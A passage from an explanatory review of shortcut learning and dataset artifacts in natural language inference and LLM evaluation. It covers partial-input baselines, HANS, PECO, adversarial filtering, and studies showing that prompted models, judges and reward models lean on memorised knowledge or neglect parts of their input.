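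| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
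| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The test confirmed the same nine clues in all three BERT training runs and the same six in all three RoBERTa runs. Both classifiers were trained on the same dataset and tested on the same edited items, so the difference must come from the classifiers. A baseline or word count computed from the dataset could not have revealed it.

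The clue in the last row has the highest odds ratio of the ten but failed the test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. The principle is right, but this clue is poor evidence for it. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the confirmed clues. It failed because there were only 27 edited items, and a test with that few would detect an effect of that size at most about a third of the time, so BERT may well use the clue even though the test didn't confirm it.

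Some of the results on RoBERTa are also less certain than the paper suggests when it calls the model "immune" to the three clues that only BERT exploits. For "no" and "none" after a premise with "there" or "is", the p-value was 0.91, and there is no sign of an effect. For the other two clues, the p-values were 0.10 and 0.17, on 75 and 47 items.

The confirmed effects may be overestimated. When an item contained several clues, the edit usually removed them together, so the effect measured for each clue includes the effects of the others. Some edits also changed the label slightly. A human reviewer checked 50 of the NLI edits and found that five had drifted, for example by turning "never" into "rarely". If a tenth of the contradictions became neutral, a classifier that read both sentences perfectly could lose up to 10 points of confidence in "contradiction" on average. BERT lost no more than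 that on any of the contradiction clues. For three of these clues, drift is an unlikely explanation because RoBERTa responded little to the same edits. It remains a possible explanation for the two contradiction clues that the test confirmed for both classifiers.

A hypothesis-only baseline can make full use of only one of the ten clues, negation in the hypothesis. The other nine also depend on the premise, though sometimes only on its length or on a word like "is". A classifier that counts shared words would change its answer when the premise changes, so it would appear to interpret the premise even though it doesn't process the meaning of either sentence.

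## Does a low score without a field mean that there is no shortcut?

A low partial-input score does not rule out a shortcut. It shows only that one type of classifier could not predict the labels well from the remaining fields. A full-input classifier may still rely on a pattern that spans several fields, such as the number of words that the premise and hypothesis share. A low score is even weaker evidence against a shortcut if the dataset's makers used a similar baseline to filter out easy items.

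### Two datasets that defeat the baseline

Feng and colleagues built two variants of SNLI with an obvious shortcut that a partial-input baseline cannot find. For the first, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" then occurs once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only baseline receives the same input all three times, so it can't beat 33.3% accuracy. A full-input classifier can get 100% by copying the premise.

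A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so the second variant splits the label between the two fields. The premise gets one of three code words (A, C or E), and the hypothesis gets one of three others (B, D or F).

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
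| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone narrows down the label.

If the rest of each SNLI sentence is kept, the hypotheses still contain their original clues, and a hypothesis-only baseline should still get about 70%. That score isn't low, but it doesn't reveal the code. In a stricter version, the dataset contains only the nine pairs of code words. Both baselines then score at chance, although a full-input classifier can solve the task by memorising the nine pairs.

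### One noun from the premise

Feng and colleagues looked for such patterns in real data by giving a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. This raised their BERT classifier's accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%. Its accuracy with the whole premise was 88.3%.

The hypothesis-only baseline gets 29.9% of the items wrong. Adding one noun from the premise raises accuracy by 4.5 points, which is 15% of those errors (4.5/29.9). Feng and colleagues write that the classifier solves 15% of the "hard" items, but this is a net figure, since the classifier may have solved more of the hard items and got some of the easy ones wrong. The whole premise raises BERT's accuracy by 18.2 points, so the noun alone provides about a quarter of that gain.

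They call the noun an artifact because it appears useless to people. In their main example, the full premise describes a boy who hangs on a pole and smiles at the camera, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", and the noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only baseline predicts "entailment", but the classifier given the noun as well correctly predicts "contradiction".

The noun seems to be of some use here. People usually smile for a camera, so a reader who had to guess might well lean towards contradiction. Feng and colleagues looked up the training items that the classifier represented most similarly. With the noun, the three nearest were all contradictions about crying children whose premises end in "camera", and two of those premises mention a smile. The classifier apparently treats the noun as a sign of a smile, an association that reflects how people pose for photographs as much as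 a quirk of SNLI.

Their other example is even less like an artifact. The noun is "train", the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, and the premise is that he is playing with a toy train. Anyone who saw "train" next to "playing with toys" could guess that the train was a toy.

Still, weak evidence is not enough for an NLI label. If the boy sobbed in front of the camera, the noun and the hypothesis would stay the same but the label would become entailment, so a classifier that relied on only those two would get it wrong. We don't know whether the full-input classifier relies on them, because it also sees the word "smiling". Asking people to label hypotheses when they can see only the noun from the premise would show how much of the 4.5 points comes from ordinary guesswork. Until someone does that, the constructed datasets are better support for the paper's argument.

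### Rules that compare the two sentences

A more harmful cross-field shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The UNMASK experiments showed that BERT and RoBERTa both use shared words as a clue on MultiNLI, and a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect this.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS for this rule and two narrower ones. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. Under the subsequence rule, it entails any unbroken stretch of its words, and under the constituent rule, any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. For each rule, the table gives a pair on which it fails, the number of MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict it, and the percentage accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on MultiNLI.

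| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Pairs for / against | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98 | 16 |

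McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 pairs in HANS from templates, with 5,000 entailments and 5,000 non-entailments for each rule. The sentences make sense even if the subject and object swap places, so a classifier can't guess the label from whether a doctor is more likely to pay an actor than the reverse.

The same BERT classifier got 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it was right about nearly all the entailments and wrong about nearly all the non-entailments. Its average over the six groups is about 55%, but it wasn't guessing, which would score 50% in every group. BERT never recognised that "The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't imply "The artist mentioned the senators". Three older networks did no better than 11% on any of the non-entailment groups.

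Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these rules. Of the training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, 89% are entailments. In over half of the exceptions, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a classifier could handle those with a second crude rule. But pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6% of the training set. BERT more likely learned a graded version, in which more shared words make entailment more probable, and then applied it to HANS, where the overlap is always complete.

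People found HANS fairly hard, too. Workers on Mechanical Turk got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they weren't following the rules that BERT seems to follow.

McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 pairs from the same templates to the training data. BERT then got 100% in every group, and its MultiNLI score hardly changed. The network could evidently represent the difference between who paid and who was paid, but training on MultiNLI alone had not led it to use that difference. But BERT may also have partly memorised the templates. When the only passive sentences in the added pairs were ones that did not entail the hypothesis, it rejected all the passive entailments in the test.

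### Leaks in a small part of the data

An average can also hide a leak that affects few items. Suppose one hypothesis in ten completely reveals its label and the other nine contain no clue. With three equally common labels, the best possible hypothesis-only classifier would get 0.1 + 0.9/3, or 40%. This is less than seven points above the majority baseline, although a tenth of the dataset can be labelled without the premise.

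Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, proposed a measure called PECO to find such pockets. They pass only the hypotheses through a trained full-input classifier and collect its internal vectors. An algorithm sorts these vectors into 50 clusters of similar hypotheses. If *P*(*j*) is the overall share of label *j*, and *P*(*j* | *i*) is its share in cluster *i*, the imbalance of the cluster is

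*s*ᵢ = ⅓ Σⱼ (*P*(*j*) − *P*(*j* | *i*))².

PECO is the area under a curve that shows how many clusters of similar hypotheses exceed each level of label imbalance. A high value means that in many clusters, most hypotheses have the same label. PECO can score premises in the same way. The table compares PECO with partial-input baselines built from RoBERTa-large. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's crowd workers wrote the revised pairs, and "debiased SNLI" is a later dataset that mixes SNLI with machine-written pairs.

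| Dataset | Field | Accuracy (%) | Points above majority | PECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Hypothesis | 71.6 | 37.8 | 0.400 |
| Revised pairs | Hypothesis | 39.0 | 5.1 | 0.351 |
| Revised pairs | Premise | 41.9 | 8.0 | 0.051 |
| Debiased SNLI | Hypothesis | 65.3 | 29.8 | 0.059 |

The revised hypotheses look nearly free of shortcuts when measured by accuracy, but almost as bad as SNLI when measured by PECO. The low accuracy may reflect a weak baseline, which had only 8,300 training pairs, compared with 550,000 for SNLI, and may have missed clues that it would have learned from a larger dataset.

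PECO has its own problems. Small clusters can have uneven labels by chance, which raises the score. The adversarially written dataset ANLI scores 0.363 as a whole, but its three parts score 0.432 to 0.559, with only 20 to 24 test items per cluster. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole score for the revised hypotheses, since the premises of the same dataset score 0.051. PECO can suggest where to look for shortcuts, but it can't replace a hypothesis-only classifier, which beats the majority baseline by 30 points on debiased SNLI even though PECO gives that dataset a low score.

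### When the baseline becomes a filter

Some dataset makers use partial-input classifiers to remove easy items before they publish. SWAG, a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video, was an early example. Each question has a context from a caption and four possible endings, of which one is the real continuation. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each context and chose among them by adversarial filtering:

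1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a group of simple classifiers on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones by their style.
3. In the test part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers recognise with ones that fool them.
4. Repeat with new splits until accuracy stops falling.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed generated endings that were gibberish or too plausible. The best classifier that saw only the endings got about 44% on the finished dataset, compared with 25% for guessing. The best classifier that also saw the context got 59%, and people got 88%.

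BERT appeared within months and got 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) then trained it on the endings alone, and it still got 74.8%, keeping about 81% of its gain over guessing. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it got 60.4%, more than the best earlier system had achieved with the full input in its original order. The endings contained strong clues that the filter's classifiers were too simple to detect.

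The filter checked only style, so by design it also kept endings that make no sense in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose. A reader can reject such an ending without seeing the context or relying on anyone's writing habits, so not all of the 74.8% reflects artifacts.

Filtering SWAG's original endings with BERT never brought BERT's accuracy below about 75%, because the language model that generated them produced text too unlike human writing. Filtering worked on endings from a better language model and produced HellaSwag, on which BERT got 47.3% and people got 95.6%. Later models reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe this as an arms race and list six filtered datasets that models essentially solved within a year or two.

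*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, which deletes whole items instead of replacing answers. A tester trains a network on a small sample of the dataset, then uses it to turn every other item into a vector. The tester then trains simple linear classifiers on many random splits to predict labels from these vectors. An item's predictability is the share of classifiers trained without it that label it correctly. AFLite deletes the most predictable items and repeats the scoring on the rest. Because the vectors represent both sentences, it can remove items with shortcuts that depend on both, which a hypothesis-only filter would miss.

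*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) used AFLite to cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000 and filtered the test items the same way. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a random sample of the same size for comparison.

| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
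| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The 23.5-point fall in the hypothesis-only score doesn't by itself show that the dataset is much cleaner. The filter used RoBERTa to remove items that were easy to predict, so RoBERTa's low scores on the remaining items are partly a result of the selection. The human error rate also rose, from 11.9% to 22.2%. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may delete items that are easy for good reasons. It probably also leaves a higher share of wrong or doubtful labels, since those are hard to predict.

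HANS is a better check because the filter didn't select its pairs. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a milder filtered version of SNLI with 182,000 pairs. On the HANS pairs whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, its accuracy was 94.1% for lexical overlap, 46.3% for subsequences and 38.5% for constituents, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. Filtering helped, even with a third of the data, but the classifier still followed the subsequence and constituent rules more often than not.

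### Is every correlation a fault?

A low partial-input score is a sensible goal only if the remaining fields should not predict the label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict view that no single feature, usually a word, should be informative about the label in a test of language understanding. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, for example, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically. A system that relies on it has learned how reviewers write rather than how words combine to express an opinion.

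They model human bias as selective rejection. Suppose a writer draws items from a pool in which a word occurs equally often with two labels, but rejects a fraction *r* of the items in which the word has the unexpected label. For every ½ of the expected kind that the writer keeps, (1 − *r*)/2 of the other kind remain, so the share of the expected label becomes

½ / (½ + (1 − *r*)/2) = 1/(2 − *r*).

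If *r* is 0.2, the share is 56% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't change this share.

To find such words, Gardner and colleagues test whether a word's share *p̂* for a label differs from the expected *p*₀ by more than chance allows, given that the word occurs *n* times:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

For SNLI, *p*₀ is 1/3, and the test includes a correction for the 28,000 words examined. A word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if at least about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore flags everyday words such as "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards entailment. When a classifier trained on SNLI received a single word as input, strongly flagged words raised the probability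 of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than unflagged words did. One-word inputs are unlike anything in SNLI, so this is only rough evidence about how the classifier treats full sentences.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that such correlations aren't all alike. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as criticism. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore likely to fail on new data, unlike the one with "amazing".

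He also uses a small grammar for sentences with a food, a verb and an adjective to show how hard the strict standard is to meet. For the food to be uninformative, people must like pizza and sushi equally often. For the verb and adjective to be uninformative too, half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones must contain a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing". People don't write that way, and a larger grammar would add more conditions. Even in a perfectly balanced dataset, changing the verb or the adjective could reverse the label, so an uninformative word can matter a great deal, as the norm does in the phone example.

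Eisenstein concludes that testers can identify harmful correlations only by using knowledge of the task. His own criterion doesn't determine which correlations are harmful in NLI, and he notes that neither approach can identify negation as suspicious. "Sleeping" raises the same difficulty. Replacing it with "standing" can change the label, so it is more like "amazing" than "pizza", yet its link with contradiction comes from crowd workers' habits.

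Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing can't succeed. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the strict standard. A classifier can still memorise the word pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will misread "not very good". If these phrases were hypotheses, a baseline that counts single words would score at chance, and one that recognises word pairs would get 100%. Balancing the pairs too would require every phrase to occur with both labels, which would leave a classifier nothing to learn.

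Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balance is undesirable, because people need default assumptions. Readers assume that an elephant is taller than a zebra and that someone who receives a gift is happy, unless they learn otherwise. A dataset that contradicted these assumptions as often as it confirmed them would teach a classifier not to hold them. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

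A hypothesis-only classifier that predicts entailment for "An elephant is taller than a zebra" is using world knowledge, not an artifact. A full-input classifier is taking a shortcut only if it still predicts entailment when the premise describes a newborn elephant beside a full-grown zebra.

The right answer when the premise mentions neither animal depends on how the classifier is used. The default works well for someone who asks a general question, but someone checking a summary against a source needs to know that the source doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models abstain or ask for more information when the context leaves the answer open. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier a sentence in which a reviewer finds, to their "great surprise", that a film differs from what they expected. The surprise could have been pleasant or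 unpleasant, but the classifier, which had no option to abstain, labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence.

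## How do the tests work on language models that are only prompted?

A tester can remove or replace a field in a language model's prompt, but the model gets no training on inputs that lack the field. If it still answers well without the field, the dataset may contain artifacts, or the model may have memorised the items, learned the relevant facts in training, or inferred the missing text. Replacing the field with text that calls for a different answer is usually more informative. Such tests have shown that some models answer from what they learned in training instead of from the text in the prompt.

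### Removing a field from the prompt

Deleting a field from a prompt is a kind of test-time removal, so the model may fail only because the input looks odd. Testers can reduce this risk by putting a few solved examples in the prompt and deleting the field from those too. The examples show the model what format to expect, but a couple of dozen are too few for the model to learn the wording patterns that a classifier learns from half a million SNLI pairs. A low score with the field deleted is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is free of artifacts.

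A high score has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | How the model finds the answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset artifact | Right answers are worded differently from wrong ones | Train a baseline on the remaining fields |
| Memorised items | The benchmark was in the model's training text | Ask for the answer without the text needed to work it out |
| World knowledge | The model knows that the hypothesis is true | Change the premise so that the hypothesis no longer follows |
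| Inference | The remaining fields reveal what the missing one said | Have the model write the missing field and compare |

World knowledge and inference are useful abilities, unlike memorising a test, but a score that comes from any of the four sources doesn't show that the model would use the missing field if it were included.

### Multiple choice without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave four open models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) the answer options of multiple-choice questions but not the questions. The items came from ARC (school science), MMLU (exam subjects from many fields) and HellaSwag. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples that also lacked their questions.

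The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was LLaMA-2's on HellaSwag, where it chose the right ending out of four 58.5% of the time, 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Style is therefore a plausible clue to the right answer, even though the dataset's makers had filtered out endings that BERT recognised as machine-written.

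To test for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues restored the question and removed everything that distinguished the options. In one prompt all four options repeated the right answer, in another they were blank, and a third had no options. Only a model that remembered the letter of the right answer could do well, and the models barely beat the majority baseline in a single case, which is good evidence that they had not memorised the letters. But a model that remembered the text of an answer but not its letter would fail all three tests, and could still recognise that text among the original options.

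The models also judged each option alone as true or false. If a model accepted *k* options and the right one was among them, it scored 1/*k*, its chance of guessing the right one from those it had accepted. It scored zero if it accepted only wrong options, and 0.25 if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they probably compared the options. For example, a model given three odd numbers and one even number might guess the even one. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one ending at a time, which suggests that the clues were in the individual endings.

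A model might also guess the question by comparing the options. In a two-step version of the test, models first wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, their accuracy was close to what they got from the options alone. When the researchers substituted a random question from the test set, accuracy was lower in 11 of 12 cases, so the models used the questions they had written.

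Balepur and colleagues then read 50 cases from ARC in which LLaMA-2 had reached the right answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and in 18 of those (42%) the invented question meant the same as the original. In 50 cases with a wrong answer, the invented question never matched the original. LLaMA-2 can evidently recover some missing questions. It is less clear whether it does so when it simply picks an option, because agreement between the two procedures on which items models got right was only moderate (average Cohen's kappa of 0.32 across models and benchmarks). Even in the two-step version, LLaMA-2 reached 32 of the 50 right answers without recovering the original question.

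### When the model already believes the hypothesis

World knowledge causes errors in NLI when a model accepts a hypothesis because it is true, even though the premise doesn't support it. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and GPT-3.5 for this problem. All three models are now several generations old. The GPT-3.5 model was text-davinci-003, the same one whose attentiveness Elazar and colleagues had found to fall as they added examples to the prompt.

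The items came from Levy/Holt, a dataset of short sentence pairs that mention the same two names or things. In one pair, the premise is that George Bush was the Governor of Texas and the hypothesis is that he is a politician from Texas. The test had three steps:

1. Give the model the hypothesis alone and ask whether it is true, false or unknown. If the model answers "true", count the hypothesis as one it believes.
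2. Replace the verb phrase of the premise with a random one that takes the same types of names, so that George Bush now merely "resided in Texas". The hypothesis stays the same but should no longer follow.
3. Ask whether the new premise entails the hypothesis, and compare the rate of wrong "entailment" answers for believed and other hypotheses.

LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to give the wrong answer when it rated the hypothesis as true, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely. In a manual check, McKenna and colleagues found that 9.6% of the random premises entailed their hypothesis. Such items would inflate the ratios only if they were more common among the hypotheses the models rated as true.

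This design is stricter than pairing each hypothesis with a premise from another example, because the new premise is still about the same people and places. The models also still had a premise, so they weren't relying on the hypothesis merely for lack of other information, as they might if the premise were deleted.

A second check is to change the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference still holds when India is replaced with Helsinki and rice with Granny Smith apples. Yet when McKenna and colleagues substituted other well-known names, GPT-3.5 recognised only 55.3% of the entailments, down from 92.3%. With rarely mentioned names it recognised 66.5%. They conclude that models use names as an index to memorised information. Well-known names may have done more harm than rare ones because what a model has learned about a famous city can count against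 the claim that it exports apples.

Finally, the researchers split the original items by whether the model's belief pointed to the correct label. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds for answering "entailment". They rescaled this area so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100. In the last two columns, placeholders such as "location X" replace the names.

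| Model | Belief fits label | Belief misleads | Fits, names hidden | Misleads, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

When belief misled them, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did only a little better than guessing. Hiding the names leaves the models with hardly anything to believe, and it removed roughly 70% of the gap between misleading items and the others for LLaMA and 76% for PaLM. Belief is therefore the main cause of the gap for those two models. GPT-3.5 still scored 48 points lower on the misleading items with the names hidden, about two-thirds of the original difference, so those items must also be harder for other reasons.

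LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so the tendency to rely on memory probably comes from that training and not from later tuning. Instructing the models to ignore what they remembered changed little.

Later papers report the same bias. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) try to exploit it by rewriting a premise into several versions that the model believes and pooling its answers. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same random replacement of premises and fine-tune models on invented facts to make them rely less on memory. Both papers share authors with the original study, so they are not independent replications.

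Word frequency may be one cause of the remaining gap. With names hidden and random premises, the three models in the 2023 study were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the hypothesis had the more common verb phrase. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) reports the same pattern in newer models. Two LLaMA-3 models, a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model scored 8 to 14 points lower on Levy/Holt items where following this pattern gives the wrong answer than on items that fit it. Fine-tuning on inference data widened the gap to 16 to 25 points, because scores rose on the items that fit the pattern and hardly changed on the others.

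Like shared words, this clue spans both sentences, and it is partly valid. A specific word like "whisper" entails a general one like "talk", and general words tend to be more common. In WordNet, a dictionary database that links specific terms to general ones, the general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific ones.

### Evidence about a different subject

A model that checks claims can also fail by connecting a claim to unrelated evidence. NLI datasets rarely train models to avoid this, because their annotators assume that both sentences describe the same event, as in the example of the boats sinking in two oceans. When a fact checker retrieves evidence from Wikipedia, that evidence may describe a different event from the claim.

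In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called RefNLI to measure the consequences. They took claims from FEVER and a similar dataset, retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each, and had a RoBERTa classifier compare the claim with every sentence. They then sampled 1,143 pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong page but RoBERTa had labelled it as entailment or contradiction, and labelled these pairs by hand. In 905 pairs, the evidence was irrelevant to the claim. For example, the claim that Wales has a region rich in coal was paired with a sentence about prospective deposits of rare-earth elements, which RoBERTa had called a contradiction. In another 135, it was unclear whether the two sentences were about the same thing. Only 66 pairs were real contradictions and 37 were real entailments.

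The table compares a T5-large classifier fine-tuned on five NLI datasets with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which received eight examples in its prompt. The precision and recall figures come from the paper, and the last two rows are calculated from them. The scores leave out the 135 unclear pairs, as the totals implied by these figures show. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | T5-large, fine-tuned | Gemini, prompted | Always "neutral" |
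|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: precision | 15.8 | 36.8 | – |
| Contradiction: recall | 92.4 | 59.1 | 0 |
| Entailment: precision | 25.8 | 56.6 | – |
| Entailment: recall | 89.2 | 81.1 | 0 |
| Neutral: recall | 53.9 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 57.7 | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| Macro-F1 | 45.6 | 68.5 | 31.5 |

T5 wrongly labelled 326 pairs as contradictions, while Gemini did so for 67. Chen and colleagues write that both kinds of model produce over 80% false contradictions and over 50% false entailments, but Gemini's figures are 63% and 43%. Gemini also recognised nine out of ten irrelevant sentences. The comparison favours Gemini, however, since most of the items were selected because a classifier much like T5 got them wrong.

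As with randomly replaced premises, a false contradiction could mean that the model ignored the evidence, or that it used the evidence but wrongly treated it as being about the claim's subject. The second explanation fits RoBERTa better. Even when the claim was true, RoBERTa predicted contradiction much more often than entailment on irrelevant pages, so it was not just rejecting claims that sounded false. Splitting Gemini's errors by whether the claim was true would show how much facts learned in training contributed to them.

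### Online comments without their context

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, ran a removal test on eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In each of the benchmark's 4,735 questions, the model must choose among five readings of an indirect or playful comment from Chinese social media. In one example, a post about emigrating on a religious visa stresses that applicants need money, and a user comments that "my Buddha ferries only the wealthy across".

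The same eight models drafted the questions, and people then checked the questions. GPT-5.5 answered 97.3% of its own questions correctly but only 63.0% of those drafted by other models, so each model's main score excludes the questions it drafted. On that measure, the models averaged 68.70% with the full context. With only the comment, the question and the options, they averaged 29.63%, compared with 20% for guessing. People given the context answered 90.8% of a sample correctly.

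The 39-point drop without the context shows that the models used it. The drop is weaker evidence about the dataset, because the models were not trained on the remaining fields. Annotators had also already discarded questions that they could answer without context, which helps explain the low score.

The researchers also tested three of the models with one kind of context removed at a time. The table shows the net number of correct answers each model lost, and that number as a share of all 4,735 questions.

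| Context removed | GPT-5.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original post | 302 (6.4%) | 351 (7.4%) | 289 (6.1%) |
| The comment being answered | 65 (1.4%) | 56 (1.2%) | 49 (1.0%) |
| Other nearby replies | 191 (4.0%) | 193 (4.1%) | 230 (4.9%) |

For each model, the three losses add up to about 12% of the questions, far less than the average fall of 39 points when all the context was removed. The kinds of context evidently overlap, so the small loss from removing the comment being answered doesn't mean the comment carries little information.

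### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models, and these judges can also neglect part of their input. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges that receive a question, an answer to grade and a reference answer that they must treat as correct. When the researchers swapped the reference for a different answer, the judges often graded by their own knowledge instead. When the new reference agreed with a judge's own knowledge, the judge graded almost as accurately as with the original. This suggests that the judges could follow the procedure but tended not to when the reference contradicted their knowledge. The guards that Sadhu and colleagues audited likewise gave the same verdicts when the written rule changed.

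Reward models for mathematics show why a tester should replace a field as well as remove it. People often use these models to score several generated solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest reward. Xu and colleagues had a small Llama model write eight solutions to each problem and a larger Llama-based reward model choose among them. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, on average over four benchmarks and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

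| What the reward model saw | Four benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution | 35.2 | 74.7 |
| Solution only | 32.2 | 68.6 |
| Solution with a different problem | 24.0 | 53.8 |
| No reward model | 24.8 | 54.0 |

The reward model provided 10.4 points of benefit with the correct problem statement, 7.4 with no statement, and none with the wrong one. Because the wrong statement removed the benefit, the model probably uses the statement when there is one and otherwise scores the solution by its steps, which often repeat enough of the problem to show what the question was.

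The result with the wrong problem doesn't support the conclusion by Xu and colleagues that reward models mainly measure consistency. A solution to one problem is almost never a solution to another, so even a perfect reward model would score all eight solutions as wrong and have no basis for choosing the one that solved the original. It would do no better than using no reward model, which is what they observed. With a stronger pair of models and sixteen solutions, the scores were 66.5% with the problem, 66.1% without it and 65.4% with the wrong one. The reward model added only 2.1 points there, too little to tell the conditions apart with confidence.

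Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, test separately whether a benchmark's labels can be predicted without the evidence and whether a judge exploits that predictability. In failure attribution, a judge reads the log of an AI agent's run and names the step that caused it to fail. This should require comparing steps. In one run, for example, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that the book was not there.

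In one set of 311 such runs, from a text-game agent called ALFAgent, comparison was unnecessary. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty step in every run. An even cruder rule, picking the last step that contains any reasoning, found it in all but one. The benchmark's makers had caused each failure by adding an instruction at one step and then letting the agent continue, and the later steps happened to record no reasoning. Yet GPT-4.1 found only 58.8% of the faulty steps and Claude Sonnet 5 only 57.2%, so neither made full use of these clues.

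To test whether judges relied on where the reasoning stopped, Xu and Gao kept the error but filled the empty steps after it with plausible reasoning from another model. They compared the prompted judges with two small Qwen models, each of which they had fine-tuned twice on the benchmark's labels.

| Judge | Accuracy on original runs (%) | Points lost with added reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 4.2 |
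| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 9.0 |
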